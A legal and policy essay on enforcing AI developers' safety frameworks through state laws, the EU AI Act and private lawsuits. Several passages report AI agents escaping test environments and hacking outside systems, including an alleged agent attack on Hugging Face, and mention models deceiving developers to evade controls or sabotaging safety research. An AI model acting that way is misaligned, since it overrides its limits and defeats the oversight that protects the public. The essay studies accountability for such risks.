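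The reporting duty makes one of the 2023 commitments legally binding. A developer must publish its report on a new model before or at release, so a repeat of Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro could now break California law if the model was above the threshold. The act exempts models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, but Google would struggle to show that a public release qualifies.

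The main penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a start-up that spends heavily on training but has little revenue could mislead the public about catastrophic risk without owing these fines. The definition of "critical safety incident" is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a government website through an open connection, without deceiving or injuring anyone, would probably not count.

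### Weakening a framework the day before a release

Suppose that Birch, the imaginary signatory with the shallow audit, is a large developer whose framework promises that two outside teams will test any model able to break into a bank's computer systems. Birch's new model is able to do this. On Tuesday Birch's managers drop the promise in a private memo, and on Wednesday they release the model untested. The old framework stays on Birch's website for another four weeks.

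All three laws give a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. Birch could try to rely on that, but it must also comply with its published framework, and because it kept the change secret, an attorney general could argue that the old text still bound it on Wednesday. When it releases the model, Birch must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. It would have to either reveal the missing tests in that report or mislead readers.

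If Birch posts the shorter framework on Tuesday evening, with a paragraph explaining that its rivals don't run such tests, it has probably complied. The three laws make it risky to weaken a framework quietly, but none of them sets a standard that the justification must meet or stops a company from weakening its framework just before a release.

Only California's law currently covers even the quiet version. New York's law will cover it from January 2027. Birch could still do the same thing in Illinois throughout 2027, because the framework duty there won't have started.

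Legislators could close most of this gap by letting a weaker policy take effect only 30 days after the company publishes it. The company in the earlier example would then have to delay its release, at a cost of about $205 million, to benefit from the weaker text. Companies sometimes need to replace a bad test quickly, so the rule would need an exception for changes that an independent assessor agreed did not weaken the policy.

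### The first complaint under SB 53

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Sam Altman had said the model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework then required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, but OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

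OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It called the wording of the framework ambiguous and said the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI's tests and internal advisers had found no such autonomy, though the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure it.

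Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence and interpreted it for itself when it released the model. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. The law protects statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but only from its ban on misleading statements. An honest misreading would therefore not excuse OpenAI if it had failed to follow its framework, though it might well reduce the fine.

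Timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's position. If it thought the sentence was unclear, it could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

California has since sued OpenAI, but mainly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned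 of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. This may be because SB 53 provides only for fines, while the Attorney General also wants a court to order changes at OpenAI. SB 53 could still matter to a case like this, because the unfair competition law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

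### The European version

The European Union's AI Act relies less on companies' own promises, because it requires the provider of any general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" to evaluate and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Those duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Providers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office, and normally submit a report on each model before release. They can show that they are obeying the Act by following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but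 both remain bound by the Act and have to show compliance another way.

Birch would therefore find it harder to weaken its framework in Europe than in the American states, where it could remove a duty by deleting a sentence from the framework. As a signatory, it would have to send the AI Office any updated framework within five business days. It would still have a legal duty to reduce systemic risks, and officials could decide that the new framework failed to do that.

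The Commission has also been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

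The first real test may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents left test environments and hacked outside systems. The Commission had reportedly asked them by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers think the EU AI Act doesn't cover internal use of a model before release, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could answer that an experimental version of a model already on the market is still the same model. If the lawyers are right, Europe's law, though stronger, omits internal use that California's SB 53 explicitly requires frameworks to cover.

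### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Officials can also negotiate duties with a single company. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the change. That October they agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

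The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security issues. The foundation's safety and security committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

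The committee's power to halt a release protects better against a weakened framework than anything in the three state laws, because that power doesn't depend on the framework. But the agreement only requires the committee to have the power, so a committee that approved every model would still comply. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

The agreement did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which involved models that OpenAI had not released, but it may have helped the state respond. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that state officials had told OpenAI of their continuing interest in the company, and that Bonta was building his office's expertise in AI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico,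 quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. Few other developers have given officials similar leverage. Google and Meta, for example, have no comparable charity to restructure. But a state that is already suing a developer could ask for similar terms in a settlement. If a judge made the settlement a court order, the company could be held in contempt of court for breaking it.

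### From a promised auditor to a required one

Illinois is the first state to legally require the audits promised in the 2026 accord. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so the audit requirement had strong support from both parties.

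The act supplies most of the details that the accord omits. From 2028, a large developer must every year hire an auditor who has experience with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor's report must cover whether the company has substantially complied, any material departures and the reasons for them, the audit's methods, and any conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

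Birch's shallow audit would not satisfy this. The act is less clear on whether Birch could keep the same consultancy and give it a proper assignment. It bars the company and the auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other, but lets the company pay for the auditor's services. A court would have to decide whether advisory fees ten times the audit fee amount to a financial interest. Illinois could avoid the question by banning auditors from selling the company anything else.

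The auditor would also compare Birch's conduct with Birch's own framework. If Birch promised little in it, even a scrupulous auditor might find little to criticise.

A signatory doesn't have to wait for 2028. SB 53 already requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Suppose Alder, the careful signatory, added a sentence promising that an independent auditor would test those safeguards and report by 30 June 2027. California could then fine Alder up to $1 million if it neither kept the promise nor properly changed it. Anyone can check the six companies' frameworks in January to see which of them have done this. (Nvidia might have no such duty, if it has never trained a model above the threshold.)

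### Whether companies will promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking its safety framework has a reason to promise less in it. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The timing suggests the law may have contributed, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI had made some of its requirements conditional on rivals' conduct earlier in 2025, before California passed the law. Competition would probably have weakened some of these promises even without the law.

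Larger fines also give companies more reason to avoid firm promises. Suppose Birch sees a 10% chance that it will one day want to break a firm promise, and expects to be caught if it does. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of at most $100,000, so Birch has little reason to reword it. With a fine of $1.5 billion, the expected cost is $150 million, and Birch's lawyers would probably replace "will" with "may" throughout the policy.

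Critics who think the states' fines are too small to deter anyone have little reason to fear that the fines will make companies timid, although legal costs and bad publicity might. The fines do look small. A company that stood to gain $96 million by skipping two weeks of tests would need to commit 96 violations at California's maximum, or 33 at New York's or Illinois's, before the fines cancelled out the gain. The acts don't explain how to count violations, so a court might treat one skipped test as a single violation or as many.

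If legislators raise fines without specifying what a framework must contain, companies will probably write vaguer frameworks. The EU AI Act avoids much of this problem by setting the basic duties itself. New York has taken a small step in the same direction by requiring detail and letting a new office in its financial regulator add reporting and publication requirements.

Legislators could instead reward companies for publishing a safety policy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This safe harbour would give companies a strong reason to publish, but unless the protocol had to meet a standard of quality, a careless developer could claim the same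 protection as a careful one. People who suffered harm would also lose a remedy.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress could pre-empt all of the state laws by passing a federal law that displaces state law on the same subject. SB 53 itself yields to any such federal law. A president can't pre-empt state laws by executive order alone, though in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

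Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them from a budget bill. The White House tried again on 20 March 2026 with proposals for Congress, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) reproduces. It proposed that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development", on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It also proposed that Congress should not create a new federal body to regulate AI.

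The proposals would let states keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws. If Congress enacted the proposals as written, they would probably preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but much of California's lawsuit against OpenAI might survive. A state could still penalise a company for advertising a test it had skipped, but could no longer require the company to have a framework that promised the test.

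A developer could satisfy all three of these laws with one detailed framework, a 72-hour reporting procedure and the Illinois audit, plus some extra filings. Lawyers disagree about how similar the laws are. Levi and colleagues call them an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, which fits the three laws better. Supporters of pre-emption say that developers can't follow fifty different sets of rules. That worry is more reasonable about states that have yet to legislate, since they don't have to use the same template.

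No federal law yet imposes comparable duties. A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme and fine them at least $1 million a day for breaking its rules. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which Democrats will control both houses. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

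A federal law could also build on the state ones. All three states let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones, though Illinois accepts only federal rules that include independent audits. Bonta has warned against giving Congress sole authority over AI, citing its long deadlock over data protection, according to The Star. His office would lose power under such a law, but the risk he describes is real. If Congress displaced the state laws before agreeing on duties of its own, a company's framework would become a voluntary promise again.

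## Private lawsuits over broken safety promises

To sue over a broken safety promise, a private plaintiff needs a loss of their own and an area of law that covers it.

Suppose a climbing gym advertises that an outside engineer inspects its ropes every year, but no engineer has ever come. A member who joined because of that promise may get some fees back. A climber who breaks a leg when a rope snaps can sue over the injury, and an investor who bought into the business because of the promise may recover what they overpaid. A neighbour who only read the advertisement has no claim.

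Some critics of AI companies are in the neighbour's position. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, by a campaigner in Hawaii, accuses the company of abandoning its key safety commitments and calls for governments to act before any harm occurs. Preventing harm is a reasonable aim for a law, but a court will usually ask plaintiffs what they have already lost or are about to lose.

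### Customers who paid for the promise

A customer's simplest claim is breach of contract. If Cedar, the imaginary developer that advertised a yearly audit without hiring an auditor, had promised the audit in its contract with a hospital, the hospital would need to show only the clause, the missing audit and its loss. The promise itself creates the duty because the hospital paid for it.

A statement on a sales page or in a letter to the White House usually isn't part of the contract, and many contracts state that they contain the whole agreement. The hospital could still sue for misrepresentation, but it would have to prove reliance, meaning that the false statement influenced its decision to buy. Minutes of a purchasing meeting might be enough to prove this. A subscriber who had never heard of the pledge could not have relied on it.

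Customers might instead argue that they are third-party beneficiaries of a company's promise to the government, meaning people outside a contract who can enforce it because the parties intended them to have rights under it. But a voluntary pledge may not be a contract, since the government typically gives nothing in return. Even a real contract with the government rarely lets the public sue. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed federal agreements that capped their prices for certain clinics. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a county running such clinics could not sue over alleged overcharging, because Congress had not given clinics that right and they could not get it indirectly through the agreements.

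Vague wording is another obstacle. Wal-Mart's contracts with its foreign suppliers stated that it "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection" to monitor working conditions. Factory workers in five countries alleged that Wal-Mart monitored badly and pressured inspectors to produce good reports. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (Gould, 2009), a federal appeals court held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had no duty to do so, partly because the contracts listed consequences for suppliers that broke the rules but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. A judge could reason the same way about the 2026 accord, which names no consequence for a company that hires no auditor.

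A company might also defend a false pledge as a contribution to political debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike tried this in *Kasky v. Nike*. After critics accused its suppliers of mistreating workers, Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky sued in 1998, alleging that the replies were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that the replies were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual statements about its own business to an audience that included likely customers. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. Nike settled in 2003, agreeing to give $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories.

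A developer's public letter about its safety tests could meet the same standard. But Kasky, who claimed no loss of his own, could not bring his case today, because in 2004 California's voters limited private suits under the state's unfair competition law to people who have lost money or property.

Someone who paid for a product because of a false claim has lost money in this sense. Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 after weeks of conversations with ChatGPT, alleges such a loss in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI promoted safety features it knew routinely failed, and he seeks a refund of his subscription fees and damages for his injuries. He paid for at least 14 months, which at $20 a month comes to at least $280.

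A $280 refund would deter OpenAI only if many customers claimed together. A million refunds of that size would cost the company $280 million. But terms of service often require each customer to arbitrate alone, and the Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Large business customers can protect themselves better by refusing to sign a contract without an audit clause and a stated remedy.

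### People whom a model has injured

A company that sells a product owes its users reasonable care, so an injured user rarely needs a safety pledge to establish that duty. To win a negligence case, the user must also prove that the company took too little care and that this caused the injury. A pledge can help show how much care was reasonable.

Many American courts let jurors consider a company's own safety rules when deciding whether it was negligent, though breaking a rule isn't automatically negligent. Virginia's courts generally keep such rules out. One argument for excluding them is that a company that sets itself high standards shouldn't be worse off in court than one that sets none.

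Keeping a weak promise does not necessarily protect a company in court either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Birch, the imaginary signatory whose auditor is a consultancy that only reads its written policies, could therefore keep the accord's auditor promise and still be negligent.

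The best-known case over shortened testing is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months. They also allege, as Florida does, that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week. They say OpenAI had planned months of testing but cut it short to launch a day before a Google event.

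The Raines are suing OpenAI for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. They cite its Preparedness Framework and its pledge to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research to support their allegation that the company put speed first, but they don't sue for breach of either. Allan Brooks makes a similar allegation in Tech Justice Law's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025), which describes an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing".

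A plaintiff who proves that a company cut its tests short must also connect the missing tests to the injury. Testing whether GPT-4o could hack a bank, for example, would not have shown how it treats a depressed teenager. The Raines have a more relevant comparison, from a report OpenAI published with GPT-5. They say that GPT-4o scored 100% on a category covering self-harm instructions when testers asked it a single question, but 73.5% over longer conversations. This suggests that a more realistic test could have found the weakness before launch. The Raines would still have to persuade a jury that OpenAI would have fixed the weakness and that the fix would have made a difference. OpenAI blames Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*.

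The Raines also claim strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was. Broken testing promises would matter much less to that claim, but judges might decide that a chatbot isn't a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but the product liability claims never reached the jury because the court did not consider social media platforms products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. If judges treat chatbots the same way, injured users will have to prove carelessness, and evidence of skipped tests will matter more.

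These cases are likely to take years. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits.

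Even before a verdict, such cases can show outsiders whether a company kept its promises. If a claim survives the early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath (discovery). The Raines' lawyers might learn what tests OpenAI planned for GPT-4o and which it dropped. But a settlement could keep much of this secret.

### When a promise creates a duty to strangers

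A developer may not owe an ordinary duty of care to someone hurt by a criminal who used its model. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A victim in that position might sue for negligent undertaking, under the rule that anyone who takes on a protective task must do it carefully. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, states the version of the rule that protects third parties. The Kansas Court of Appeals quotes the section in full in *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, and California has adopted it too, according to Advocate's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*.

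The section applies to someone who provides a service to another and should recognise that a third person's safety depends on it. If they do the work carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, they are liable if at least one of these conditions holds:

- their carelessness increased the risk of harm
- they had taken over a duty that the other owed to the third person
- the harm happened because the other or the third person relied on them.

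Most safety pledges fit this rule badly. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had said they would not allow alcohol at their son's party but did nothing to prevent it, and a teenage guest died. The Illinois Supreme Court held that stating an intention without acting on it was not an undertaking. A company's internal plan may not count either. In *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, the Kansas courts held that a shop's emergency plan was not an undertaking to shelter its customers from tornadoes.

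A plaintiff would also struggle to show that a skipped test increased an existing risk, because Delaware courts have required "a physical change to the environment or material alteration of the circumstances". Together, these rulings mean that a developer that promised a test and never started it could be safer from this claim than one that ran the test badly. A patient would have a much better case if a hospital had relied on the developer, dropping its own tests because the developer had begun testing for it.

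Negligent undertaking requires a service to "another," and a company that tests its own model may not be providing one. That could be why Lines brings this claim only against Sam Altman personally. Lines alleges that Altman took over OpenAI's duty to make GPT-4o safe and then ordered staff to finish the work within days.

The rule suits external auditors better because they provide a service to someone else. The California Court of Appeal has used section 324A to consider when a safety consultant working for an employer owes a duty to the employer's workers. If Alder's auditor, which agreed to a thorough audit, carelessly missed a flaw that hurt a user, the user could make a similar argument. Birch's consultancy would probably owe much less because it agreed to do much less. Unfortunately, this gives cautious auditors a reason to prefer contracts like Birch's.

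### Investors who bought shares

Investors who sue for securities fraud must usually prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, that the statement mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. They must also show that they relied on the statement, but courts presume this for widely traded shares because a false statement can distort the price everyone pays.

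A general promise to behave well rarely meets this test. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued the health insurer Cigna after federal regulators barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. They pointed to its code of ethics and its statements that it had policies for complying with the law. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case. It called the suit "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and treated the code of ethics as puffery.

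Specific statements about safety can give investors grounds to sue. Before a 2010 explosion killed 29 people at one of its mines in West Virginia, the coal company Massey Energy had told investors that it put safety first and had published favourable accident figures. Investors sued, alleging that the figures were false. In 2012 a judge allowed the case to go ahead, and it later settled for $265 million.

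A safety framework could contain both kinds of statement. "We are committed to responsible development" resembles Cigna's code, while "two outside teams tested this model before release" is a factual claim that investors can check against the company's records. The 2026 accord creates no duty to investors, but if Birch told shareholders that an auditor had confirmed its safety controls worked, they could sue over that statement.

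Shareholders' claims can be much larger than the fines in state AI laws. Suppose Birch is worth $500 billion and its shares fall 4% when the truth about the audit comes out, a loss of $20 billion. If people who bought shares after the false statement hold a tenth of the company, they could claim up to $2 billion.

The rule is stricter for initial public offerings. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and the law that protects some predictions made with suitable warnings doesn't apply. Anthropic's offering therefore gives its lawyers a good reason to check every statement about safety testing against the company's records.

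Investor suits are an awkward way to protect the public. The company pays, so its current shareholders bear much of the cost of compensating other shareholders, though insurers often pay part. Investors also have no claim if the share price doesn't fall, as might happen if the market learned that a company had skipped a promised safety test and expected it to make more money as a result.

### Shareholders who sue the directors

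Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Under the Delaware rule known as *Caremark*, after a 1996 case, they must show more than poor judgement. The directors must have made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring important risks, or have had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes killed 346 people, and the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

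The accord's board committee could protect a signatory's directors from the accusation that they had no oversight system, but it would also make ignoring a warning legally riskier for them. Alder's directors ordered changes when their auditor reported three releases without a required test. If they had ignored the report, it might have become the main evidence against them.

The directors' duty comes from company law rather than the pledge, and Delaware judges are more willing to apply *Caremark* to legal violations than to ordinary business risks, so breaking a purely voluntary promise might not be enough to support a claim. A state law that requires a developer to comply with its own framework therefore also helps shareholders who sue, even though only the attorney general can collect the fine.

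Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Such corporations must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware lets shareholders sue over that balance only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Members of the public whom the purpose is meant to benefit can't sue.

### Donors and founders

Elon Musk helped start OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. In 2024 he sued the company and its CEO, Sam Altman, arguing that they had broken a founding promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone.

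State attorneys general normally police charities, and donors have a much smaller role. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), Musk began with 26 claims, and the judge dismissed the three he brought on behalf of the non-profit because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring them. He could still argue that his own donations created a charitable trust, an arrangement in which the recipient must use money for an agreed purpose. OpenAI replied that the donations weren't specific enough to create one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

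In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). The jury did not decide that question because it found on 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He may struggle, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact and the judge saw substantial evidence for this one.

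The case therefore didn't settle whether a founding promise can bind an AI developer, but it showed how hard it is to time a lawsuit over a promise that a company abandons gradually. A donor who sues at the first small change may have too little evidence, while one who waits until the breach is obvious may be too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to end the case over timing, because Musk gave a different account of when events happened. A dated promise, like the accord's auditor promise, largely avoids this problem.

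University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the verdict shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a non-profit's duties. Musk is an unusual plaintiff to generalise from, since he could afford years of litigation and owned a competitor. A typical donor would have less money for lawyers but perhaps a simpler motive.

### When damages deter and when they can't

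In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits have the advantage over regulation when companies know more about their risks than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the best precautions itself. Lawsuits also cost society little when accidents are rare, since nobody has to inspect companies that cause no harm. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not afford to pay for the harm or might not be sued.

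Shavell thought that using liability and regulation together was often best, and frontier AI seems a good candidate for that. Developers know much more than officials about their own models, which favors liability. But they might cause harm that is too large for them to pay for or too hard to trace to them, which favors regulation.

Damages, like fines, deter less when a company is unlikely to have to pay them. Suppose a careless release would cause $200 million of harm, but only one such release in five leads to a payment. If damages equal the harm, the company's expected payment is $40 million, so it would not spend $50 million to prevent all of the harm. To raise the expected payment to $200 million, damages must be five times the harm, or $1 billion.

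In general, if a harm H leads to payment with probability p, damages have to be H/p. But a company can't pay more than its assets, A, so full deterrence is impossible when

H/p > A

If the company in the example has $600 million in assets, its expected payment can't exceed one-fifth of that, or $120 million, so it would still refuse to spend $150 million on a precaution that prevented $200 million of harm. A company with $100 billion in assets reaches its limit when the harm is $20 billion. For a $1 trillion disaster, its expected payment would be at most 2% of the harm.

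Raising damages can also deter companies too much. William Landes and Richard Posner, in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975), pointed out that a government can combine a high fine with a small enforcement staff, but a high private award attracts more people to enforce the law. If damages of $1 billion drew in enough lawyers that half of all careless releases led to payment, the company would expect to pay $500 million for $200 million of harm. It might then spend far too much on precautions or drop a useful product. They also noted that a public agency can ignore trivial violations, while someone suing for profit has no reason to ignore them.

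The warning about excessive private lawsuits applies best to breaches that lawyers can find easily, such as a missing web page. A skipped internal test is much harder to find, so private plaintiffs are more likely to miss it than to sue over it too often.

An AI disaster could be too large for any company to pay for, so nobody could collect damages afterward. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that reveals the larger risk.

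For example, suppose a release creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $100 million. If the release also creates a 1 in 50 chance of a related accident that costs $200 million, a court could add $5 billion in punitive damages after that accident. The company's expected punitive damages before release would then be $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

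This would reward a developer for precautions that no pledge or regulation mentions. But the court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in the estimate would mean a tenfold error in the award. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would allow them without it. The Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 25 times the compensation. Weil's reasoning about incentives is persuasive, but legislators would probably have to act before courts could apply it, and the constitutional limit might remain even then.

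He also proposes strict liability for harm from certain dangerous AI systems. A developer would then have to pay victims even if it had kept every promise, so they would not need to prove a breach. The developer would still have a reason to keep its promises if doing so prevented accidents.

### Letting more people sue

A private right of action lets an injured person, not only the government, sue over a violation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give the public no such right when a developer fails to publish or follow its safety framework. California does let employees sue over retaliation for reporting certain dangers. The EU AI Act doesn't give injured people a right to damages, though other European or national laws may.

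A statute that doesn't let victims sue directly can still help a plaintiff. Lines argues that California's rules against practising medicine without a licence define the care OpenAI owed him, whether or not he can sue under them. Under the state's evidence code, breaking a law can create a presumption of negligence if the injury is of the kind the law was meant to prevent. If a judge accepts his argument, victims might try the same argument with SB 53. But SB 53's rules on frameworks aim to prevent catastrophes, so they would probably not help one injured user.

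Private plaintiffs can sue even when officials hold back to stay on good terms with the companies. Privacy law offers a comparison. In 2008 Illinois passed a law on the use of fingerprints and face scans that lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general, who brought the first case in 2022. By then Facebook had agreed to pay Illinois users $650 million. Texas got $1.4 billion from the same company in 2024, so public enforcement was slower but, in this case, brought in more money.

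The Illinois law also shows that private lawsuits can expose companies to excessive damages. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the restaurant chain White Castle could owe damages for every scan of an employee's finger, not just the first. White Castle estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion. The next year, legislators changed the law so that repeated scans of one person counted as a single violation.

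When many plaintiffs sue, judges may also interpret the same promise differently, so a developer could win one case and lose another. A federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause one wrongful death suit against OpenAI while related cases continued in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Private plaintiffs also may not want more safety. The four subscribers who brought the antitrust suit in September, for example, complain that developers agreed to slow down.

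The hardest objection to answer seems to be that private suits, like larger fines, would lead companies to promise less. If a law let each of 10 million subscribers claim $100 when a developer broke its published framework, one breach could cost the developer $1 billion. A right to sue therefore works better when legislators, rather than the company, decide what the company must do.

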